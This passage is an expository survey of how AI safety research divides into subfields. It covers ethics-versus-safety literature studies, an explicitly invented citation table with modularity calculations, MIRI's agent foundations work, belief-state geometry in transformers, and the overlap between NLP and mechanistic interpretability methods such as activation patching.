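Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences. No conference is devoted entirely to AI safety, so the safety papers are 383 from an earlier systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), plus 1,397 from a list of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers.

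The researchers used a computer to find distinctive words, and then one of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. This researcher categorised each paper first using the list for its own field, then using both fields' lists together. An overlap appears when a paper from one field fits a category from the other.

They found seven kinds of risk that both sides study, including opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. Both sides also use some of the same tools, such as methods that highlight which parts of an input most affected a decision, but often for different purposes. Ethics researchers usually want explanations that help people hold a system to account after it has failed, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure.

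Other subjects belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers often involve people in designing the systems that affect them, but safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, a subject the ethics papers did not cover.

By the transfer test, the shared tools are evidence against a real boundary, at least for interpretability. The separate methods are harder to judge. Nobody has reported that participatory design fails when safety researchers try it, but very few may have tried.

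Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the ethics papers by where they were published and most of the safety papers by where their authors worked, so the contrast between the two collections may partly reflect differences between conference papers and work from large laboratories. By Silva and Oduro's count, about two-thirds of ethics papers at major conferences appear outside the specialist ethics venues, and the ethics collection would miss them.

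Whether governance research counts as safety or ethics depends on the study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as safety because GovAI is on their list of safety organisations. In Roytburg and Miller's data, the phrase "AI governance" would move the same papers towards ethics.

The safety and ethics literatures are becoming more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, as Kirchner and colleagues had done, and found that the average similarity between the collections rose over the years. Safety papers moved towards the ethics average more than ethics papers moved towards the safety average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Both sides may also now be writing mostly about language models, which would bring their vocabularies together even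 if they never read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding, which they did not examine, may be one of the main causes of the hostility between the two sides.

### Citations between the four subfields

Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between interpretability, evaluations, governance and agent foundations, though it would be the most direct way to measure the boundaries between these subfields. The table uses 1,000 invented citations to illustrate what such a count could show. Each row shows where one subfield's citations go.

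| Citing subfield | Interpretability | Evaluations | Governance | Foundations | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 240 | 40 | 5 | 15 | 300 |
| Evaluations | 45 | 195 | 55 | 5 | 300 |
| Governance | 10 | 80 | 208 | 2 | 300 |
| Foundations | 15 | 2 | 3 | 80 | 100 |
| Total received | 310 | 317 | 271 | 102 | 1,000 |

The numbers on the diagonal are citations within a subfield. They add up to 723, so homophily is 72.3 per cent. For citations, which have a direction, modularity is

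Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢbᵢ)

where eᵢᵢ is the share of all citations that stay inside subfield i, aᵢ is the share that subfield i makes, and bᵢ is the share it receives. If citations were random, the share inside the subfields would be

(0.3 × 0.310) + (0.3 × 0.317) + (0.3 × 0.271) + (0.1 × 0.102) = 0.280

Modularity is 0.723 minus 0.280, or about 0.44. Most people who analyse networks would call that a clear division into groups.

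The table's individual cells are more informative. Governance researchers make 300 citations, and evaluations receive 31.7 per cent of all citations, so chance would produce 95 from governance to evaluations. The table has 80, or 0.84 of the chance rate. For interpretability, chance would produce 93 and the table has 10, or 0.11 of the chance rate. In this invented field, governance researchers cite evaluations almost as often as they would if there were no boundary between the two areas, but they rarely cite interpretability.

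Another way to compare boundaries is to merge two subfields and see how far modularity falls. Merging evaluations with governance would lower it from 0.44 to 0.40, while merging evaluations with interpretability would lower it to 0.34. Both drops support keeping the subfields separate, but the boundary between evaluations and governance is weaker.

A real difference between the problems or a historical accident could equally well produce the ten citations in a table like this. Perhaps regulators need test results and have no use for activations, much as one thermometer was enough for each room in Simon's building. In that case, governance researchers would ignore interpretability papers however the field had started. Or perhaps governance researchers never come across interpretability papers because they work at policy institutes, apply to different funders and go to different conferences.

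Separating these explanations requires each paper's employer, funder and venue. The simplest check is to look only at organisations that employ both governance and interpretability researchers. If governance researchers there still cite interpretability at about 0.11 of the chance rate, working in different places is not the main reason, but if the figure rises to 0.7, working in different places probably is the main reason.

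A regression can handle all three controls at once. For every pair of papers in which the later could have cited the earlier, it would estimate

log-odds(citation) = α + β·S + γ·E + δ·F + ε·V

where S is 1 if the papers belong to the same subfield and 0 otherwise, and E, F and V do the same for employer, funder and venue. Belonging to the same subfield multiplies the odds of a citation by e^β. Suppose this factor is 6 without the controls. If it is still 5 with them, the subfields divide people in a way that these institutions don't explain. If it falls to 1.2, institutions account for nearly all of the division.

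Neither result would be conclusive. Interpretability researchers may work at AI companies because the best models are there, so controlling for employer could remove part of a real difference between problems. If the factor stayed high, mentors or fellowships, which the equation omits, could still explain it. People who change jobs would provide better evidence. If a researcher moves from a university to a company, keeps working on the same problem and soon cites a different set of papers, the new colleagues are a more likely cause than the problem.

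Some of the necessary data already exist. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, identified 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 that three large machine learning conferences have accepted since 2019. It records each paper's topic and venue. A search of the full texts confirmed links to safety organisations or funders for only about 600 papers, so someone would still have to identify the employers and funders behind most of the others. It lists citation networks as possible future work.

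These conferences would be a poor place to study two of the four subfields, however. The dataset has 657 papers on interpretability but only 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations, 27 on agent foundations and 26 on policy and governance. Silva and Oduro's larger collection has the same problem. It has six agent foundations papers from 2020 and about eight from 2025, and their share of its safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. A citation count across all four subfields would have to include policy reports and forum posts. These often have no formal reference list, so someone would need to extract their links by hand or with a language model.

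## Agent foundations after its main institute changed course

Agent foundations barely appears in conference data because most of the work was published as technical reports and forum posts. Much of it came from one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. If the subfield depended entirely on MIRI, it should have dissolved after this change.

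### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

MIRI's founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Eliezer Yudkowsky started the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such AI safe. It spent several years mainly building communities, and made agent foundations its focus only in 2013.

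MIRI's reasons at the time had more to do with people than with the structure of the problem. MIRI (2013) wrote that good research on AI strategy was hard to buy, because few people could do it, and that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory. Mathematics could also reach a wider audience, because a mathematician could enjoy a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker, apparently MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, said that technical work had to start "since no one else will". He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical research, a reason that does concern how the problems depend on one another.

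Other groups' plans affected the choice too. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most outreach and strategic research to institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere. The founding agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), covered only problems that few people were already studying. It described program verification (proving that software meets its specification) as absolutely crucial for very reliable programs, but left it out, mainly because an active community already worked on it. If other groups had been working on different problems, MIRI would presumably have chosen a different agenda.

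According to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute gave that agenda the title "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one, on machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) allocated about half of the institute's research time to the machine learning agenda.

### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the subfield's central problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen, affects it only with a controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent because she has no clear equivalent of the screen and controller, is too small to store a full model of her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything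 around her.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is a good mathematical theory of Alexei's situation. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, weights each one by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so it never appears in the worlds it considers. Demski and Garrabrant had no comparable theory for Emmy.

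An agent like her can get even an easy choice wrong. Suppose a program whose only goal is money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It has access to its own code, and it searches for a proof of a statement like "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

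Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the program found a proof of P, it would take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the ten, and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this from its own code. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Given enough time, the program proves P and takes the five.

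The reasoning contains no mistake, so more thinking doesn't help. The program lacks a sound way to reason about actions it won't take. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't provide one, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is 0/0 if the program is certain that it won't do A.

### Facts that nobody has computed yet

Agents with limited time are also uncertain about mathematics. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. The answer is fixed, but someone can know the program and still not know its output until they do the calculation. They can resolve this uncertainty only by thinking more, not by observing the world as they would with a coin toss. Mathematicians are uncertain in the same way about a conjecture with plenty of evidence but no proof.

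Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is a 7. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent is a price of 30 cents. Their logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices with a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (reasonably fast).

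For example, suppose a reasoner always prices a share at 20 cents if it pays a dollar when the nth digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell the reasoner one share for each digit and pay out about one time in ten, making an average of 10 cents a share. After a thousand digits the trader's profit would be about $100, and it would keep growing. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to move its price towards 10 cents, which matches the sensible probability of 10% for anyone with no quick way to predict the digits.

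Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner meeting this one criterion will have beliefs that become consistent in the limit, and will learn many patterns in mathematics before it can prove them. They also give an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it wastes computing power and has poor guarantees about how soon its probabilities become good. They call it "ultimately impractical".

### Any agent, or one group's idea of an agent?

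Neither example mentions neural networks. An agent will be part of the world it acts on and won't have time to do every calculation, however engineers build it. No experiment on a language model could refute Löb's theorem. People with very different backgrounds had also raised some of the same questions. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about uncertainty over logical facts in 1950, as did Ian Hacking in 1967. Since 1969, philosophers have debated how to choose when someone else has accurately predicted the choice.

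Soares and Fallenstein argue from the history of chess that such theory is useful. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an agent acting in the real world.

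Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields applications came before theory. A reader who commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought the two would have to develop together. Deep learning has fitted that expectation well so far, since companies built very capable models without solving any of the agenda's problems. This doesn't refute the agenda, because Soares and Fallenstein had predicted that people could build powerful systems without the theory. They claimed that people could not make those systems safe without it, and that remains open.

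The case for historical accident is stronger when it comes to why these particular problems were grouped together. MIRI's *2013 in Review* defined its subject, for most purposes, as "what Yudkowsky thinks of as Friendly AI research". Good and the philosophers had not thought of themselves as working in one field. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problems are interconnected parts of a single problem. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which events count as the agent's own actions. That is a real argument for keeping the problems together, but Demski and Garrabrant were members of the institute that had already grouped them, and a handful of people wrote much of the foundations cluster that Kirchner and colleagues found.

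The agenda's picture of an agent also reflects the period in which it was developed. An agent that searches for proofs, has an explicit goal and rewrites its own code has little in common with a model trained on text. Demski and Garrabrant expect a version of the five-and-ten problem to arise even in agents that don't use proofs, because an agent that wrongly believes an action is bad may never try it and so never find out. That seems plausible, but this version is a much more ordinary problem than the one in the proof, and machine learning researchers already know it as a failure to explore.

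So other people would probably have asked many of these questions, but they might well not have grouped them into one subfield. A real boundary also doesn't make a subfield valuable. Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, scored agent foundations low for helpfulness in a later overview.

Agent foundations is separable from interpretability in one direction, since its theorems can be proved without understanding neural networks. Interpretability depends on agent foundations more than it appears to. One of the 2014 agenda's problems, ontology identification, concerns a system asked to produce as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system's model of the world doesn't use atoms, it is unclear how to find diamond in it. A researcher who looks for a concept such as deception among a language model's activations faces much the same difficulty.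 Solving the general problem would help with this particular one, so the boundary between the two fields is weak here.

### What happened after MIRI stepped back

MIRI began moving away from agent foundations long before 2024. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to largely unpublished research that involved more engineering and aimed to build safe AI without relying on the usual machine learning methods. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that this project had "largely failed". The update did not extend that verdict to agent foundations, and it named two pieces of foundational work as the year's most interesting public research. These were Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the line between agent and environment depends on how one divides up a situation, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong.

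MIRI changed course in 2024 because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop the most advanced AI development, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Bourgon attributes the new hope to the public response to ChatGPT and to warnings of extinction. He doesn't say that the mathematics had turned out to be confused. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run and that agent foundations could supply theory for safety standards. In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team replied to a forum post by Roko (2024) that the institute still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

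MIRI's withdrawal from agent foundations is a flawed natural experiment because it happened in stages over about eight years. Language models improved greatly over the same period, which would have drawn people away from abstract theory anyway. There are also too few conference papers on agent foundations to show whether the subfield shrank. The remaining theorists' choice of topics is more informative.

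John Wentworth, who has mostly worked as an independent researcher, studies natural abstractions. His hypothesis is that very different minds will tend to summarise the world with the same concepts, because the world itself makes some summaries much more useful than others. With David Lorell he has made this precise. A summary of several observations is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- once the summary is known, the observations tell you nothing more about one another
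- anyone could work out the summary even if any one observation were missing

A bent coin's bias is a good example. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one toss from the others, and 999 tosses reveal the bias almost as well as 1,000 do. Under these conditions, one agent's summary can be translated into another's. This makes ontology identification much easier if the concepts people care about meet the same conditions, but the theorem, though still true, helps much less if concepts such as "deception" or "wellbeing" don't.

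Timaeus, a research organisation, uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory describes which solutions a learning system prefers as it sees more data. In its simplest form, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest value of

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data points, L is the solution's average error, and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be far smaller. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while another has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 60. The simpler one wins until about 54,500 data points, and then the more accurate one takes over. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes during learning, and Timaeus looks for them in real networks. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner,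 however, and nobody trains large models that way, so how well the prediction carries over has to be tested case by case.

The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has stayed closer to logical uncertainty. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit, describes the center's reputation as unusually theoretical and abstract. Its researchers look for principled ways to estimate what a neural network will do from its weights, without running it on enormous numbers of inputs. The network's average output is mathematically determined but would take too much computation to find exactly, like a distant digit of π.

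So mathematical theory about AI survived, along with some of MIRI's questions. Wentworth and Christiano's group took up versions of those questions, while Timaeus started from a different theory and studies trained networks. Few of these people work on the five-and-ten problem. This is roughly what one would expect if the questions were real but the way they were grouped was particular to MIRI. However, the groups are not fully independent evidence, because MIRI's 2013 strategy cites a paper led by Christiano as an example of the mathematics MIRI wanted.

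The funders also stayed much the same. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (roughly 69 per cent of the total), $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both supported a 2026 paper from Simplex, a newer theory group. Its other backers include the Astera Institute and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, through a grant that OpenAI funded. Because two of MIRI's main donors were still funding this kind of theory after MIRI changed course, its case can't show whether the work would survive without them.

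### A prediction about the inside of a transformer

Simplex's founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, have produced the clearest case of theory leading to an experiment. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started by asking what a transformer has to keep track of to predict as well as possible. A transformer is the type of network behind language models, and it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

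They studied text from hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. One such machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who sees only the digits must work out where in the cycle it is. This observer's belief is a list of probabilities, η, one for each hidden state. After seeing token x, the observer should change it to

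η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to one. An observer who starts with no idea and sees a 1 should think there is a two-thirds chance that the random digit comes next. If another 1 follows, that digit must have been the random one, so the observer knows exactly where the machine is.

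If a machine has three hidden states, each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a machine called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only on Mess3's output would contain this pattern in its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

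They trained the transformer, recorded its 64 numbers for every possible input, and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the ideal beliefs. The fractal appeared in that plane. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not an artifact of the regression.

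Shai and colleagues used a second machine to test whether the network stores more than its prediction of the next token. In the 0–1–random example, an observer who has seen only 0 then 1 and one who has seen only 1 then 0 should both give the next digit even odds. But the first knows that the digit after it will be 0, while the other gives that only a one-in-four chance. The second machine is more complicated, but it too can leave observers with different beliefs and the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

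These machines had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the experiment didn't show that the network used the pattern. Later work has addressed some of these limits. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, modifies the ideal pattern. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six ordinary language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They could read the ideal beliefs from the activations, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the internal belief with a different one, the models' predictions changed to match. But they chose machines that the models already predicted well, and it is still unclear whether the extra information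 about later tokens affects what the models do.

The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features that might encode beliefs, such as whether a passage is in the first or third person. Five of the 13 passed at least one of two versions of the main test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. But when Levinson tried to steer the model's output with these groups, the best scored 0.419 and a random group scored 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

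This is a real transfer from mathematics to experiment, because the theory specified a strange shape before the experiment found it. But the mathematics came from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, rather than from agent foundations as MIRI understood it. The 2024 paper cites nothing from MIRI. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a follow-up, points out that reinforcement learning researchers reached the same idea by another route, which it traces back to 1965. Several groups arrived at belief states separately, which is good evidence that the concept is not an accident of one community.

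The experiments also put the transformer in Alexei's position. It observes a process that it cannot affect, the process is small enough to model completely, and the task doesn't require it to reason about itself. So far, the link to MIRI's original problems is mostly shared vocabulary, such as "belief" and "Bayesian". The results don't test any theory of embedded agency or logical uncertainty.

In a funding request on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, Simplex says it wants to create a "foundational science for AI Safety", while MATS lists the group's focus as interpretability. Both descriptions are accurate, so a boundary between theory and the study of real networks would divide the group's work. The transfer test therefore counts against a boundary there. The boundary around embedded agency has not had a comparable test. Such a test would involve deriving a prediction from a theorem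 about agents like Emmy, then looking for it in a model that has to reason about its own future actions.

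## Two research communities studying the inside of language models

Shai and colleagues fitted a regression to a transformer's activations to find beliefs inside it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, had been training similar probes on neural networks since about 2016, mostly to look for grammar. In about 2021 a second group, many of them from AI safety, began to study the inside of language models and called their work mechanistic interpretability.

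### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word, two for methods and two for people.

| Use | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causes of a network's output among its internal values |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's activations or weights |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by the mechanistic interpretability community |
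| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

Their example of the narrow technical sense is a language model that reads "ABABA" and uses induction heads to predict "B". Induction heads are a type of attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. They search for an earlier "A", while other heads pick up the token that followed it. A probe that detects whether a noun is plural is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, because it shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

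The uses of "mechanistic" conflict in practice. When an NLP researcher alters a neuron and measures the effect, the work meets the strict definition, but others may not call it mechanistic. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas remarked that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers into the two communities by their lead authors' backgrounds. They counted a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors had entered the field through mechanistic interpretability or AI alignment, and as NLP if its lead authors had close ties to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Because they did not sort by method, any overlap in methods between the two communities is not a product of the sorting.

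### From image classifiers to language models

The NLP community set up its institutions first. Its BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. In 2020 ACL added a dedicated track for interpretability and analysis to its main conference.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. Most people who explained image classifiers used these maps, and critics had begun to doubt that they were reliable. The term first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles on image classifiers that Olah and other OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, so a new name was reasonable.

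Several of these researchers then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the Circuits work turned to language models. NLP researchers were already studying these models with similar aims and methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion over terms a "historical accident".

Newcomers who followed Olah's group had few chances to meet NLP researchers. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed language models might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community advised against publishing, in case the results helped companies build dangerous models. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community was growing.

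Part of the separation probably had nothing to do with AI safety. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) linked 32,559 papers from NLP, machine learning and computer vision by relations such as one paper addressing another's limitations. Papers in each field were linked to one another more often than chance would produce, and the gap was widest between NLP and vision, the two fields Olah's colleagues had moved between. Ordinary citations showed the same pattern.

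### One experiment with two names

The overlap is easiest to see in a technique both communities use. NLP researchers took it from medical statistics, where it is called causal mediation analysis. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the illness from its effect through the aspirin.

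In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the parts of a language model as mediators, like the aspirin, to find which neurons and attention heads carry gender bias. Their measure, y, is the probability that the model continues a sentence with "he" divided by the probability that it continues with "she". After "The nurse said that", y is 0.14. After "The man said that", it is 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in y, which is about 94.

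To find out how much of this effect passes through one neuron, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. Run "The nurse said that" and record y.
2. Run "The man said that" and save the neuron's value.
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, but replace the neuron's value with the saved one, and record the new y.

The indirect effect is then

indirect effect = y(nurse, neuron from man) / y(nurse) − 1

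In the table, the first two rows are real measurements and the third is invented to complete the example.

| Run | "he" | "she" | y | Natural log of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 | −1.98 |
| Man | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | 2.57 |
| Nurse, with the neuron's value from man | 6.0% | 20.0% | 0.30 | −1.20 |

The neuron's indirect effect is about 1.17, meaning that replacing this one value more than doubles y.

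*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the mechanistic community's version. A researcher picks two similar prompts, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and saves some activations from the first. The researcher then runs the second prompt with those activations pasted in and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. These are the same three runs, and the paper lists causal mediation analysis among the technique's other names.

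People who patch activations often compare logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, which is shown in the last column of the table. On that scale, the replacement accounts for 0.77 of the 4.55 difference between the nurse and man sentences, or 17 per cent. Measured by y, it accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the total effect. A reader who saw only one of these figures could easily misjudge the neuron's importance. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and method can change the conclusions. Vig and colleagues also tried other metrics, but their main findings still held.

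The two vocabularies also match when researchers reverse the experiment and paste the neuron's value from the nurse sentence into the man sentence. In mediation analysis, the result is the direct effect, the part of the change that doesn't pass through the neuron. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, the reversed experiment tests whether the neuron is necessary for the model's response to "man", while the original tests whether it is sufficient.

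They explain why researchers may need both directions, restoring components and spoiling them. If an output needs two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but spoiling either one breaks the output. If either component is enough alone, restoring one fixes the output, but spoiling one does nothing. Vig and colleagues had looked for such interactions by replacing all the attention heads at once and comparing the effect with the sum of the heads' separate effects. The two differed by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent, so the heads acted mostly independently on this task.

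### What each community accepts as proof

Vig and colleagues measured how much each component contributes to a bias, averaging the effects of neurons over 2,873 sentences about professions. As a check, they compared the total effect in the trained network, 112, with the total effect in an untrained network of the same design, 0.12. In a separate test on attention heads, replacing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as replacing all of them.

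*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had a more ambitious aim, which was to explain how the same small model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The researchers looked for a circuit, a set of components that together do the task. They judged the circuit by whether it performed as well as the whole model, contained every component the model uses for the task, and contained nothing irrelevant.

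This is a higher standard than an average effect, but the mechanistic community doesn't apply it consistently. Heimersheim and Nanda say that they and many others typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. Sparse autoencoders, which are popular in the community, rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They provide only correlational evidence until someone intervenes on the features. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the overlap between mechanistic and causal research as "significant, but not total". An NLP paper from 2020 can have stronger causal evidence than a later paper with "mechanistic" in its title.

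### Who uses interpretability research

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested how much interpretability research influenced the rest of NLP. This matters because newcomers would have had a good excuse for missing the field if it had been obscure. Starting with every paper published at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, they followed citations to build a network of 185,384 papers. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability.

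The number of interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. Other researchers cited them often. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of being cited more than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better against interpretability that year.

Most of the citations came from outside interpretability, although this finding depends on a program that classified each paper by topic from its title and abstract. In two checks, the program correctly separated interpretability from other topics 78.1 and 87.8 per cent of the time. When it misclassified an interpretability paper as another topic, it would have counted the citations in that paper as coming from outside.

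A paper can cite a result without depending on it. Mosbach and colleagues used Semantic Scholar's labels, which mark some citations as highly influential. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 22 had at least one such citation to interpretability work. The team concludes that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. That seems right for the field's best-known models and datasets, but 22 out of 50 is a substantial share. Among the papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias.

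The survey supports the same conclusion. Sixty per cent of the respondents who worked on other subjects said that interpretability had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought NLP would still have progressed over the previous five years without interpretability, but more slowly. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than others did.

So the NLP work was well known within NLP. The study cannot show how often the two communities cited each other, because its starting set left out BlackboxNLP, machine learning conferences and forum posts. Its definition of interpretability and analysis also includes research that examines only models' behaviour.

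### The charge of reinvention

Once mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers publicly accused them of rediscovering old results. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

Activation patching is a good example. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited the technique to a paper from that year, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups, including Vig's, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed the technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for it. By 2024, he and Heimersheim were citing Vig's paper first in their list of earlier uses.

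Repeating old mistakes is a bigger problem than failing to credit earlier work. NLP researchers learned that probes can mislead when some appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations, and they began to demand better controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms of probes also apply to newer mechanistic methods, including sparse autoencoders. Researchers who start with papers from 2021, as popular guides to the field often do, may have to relearn these lessons.

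Defenders reply that the aims differed. Nanda's guide said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research. The defenders are partly right. NLP researchers often ask what a model has learned about language, while many mechanistic researchers hope to make a dangerous system safer. The mechanistic community also contributed new findings. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, and the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together.

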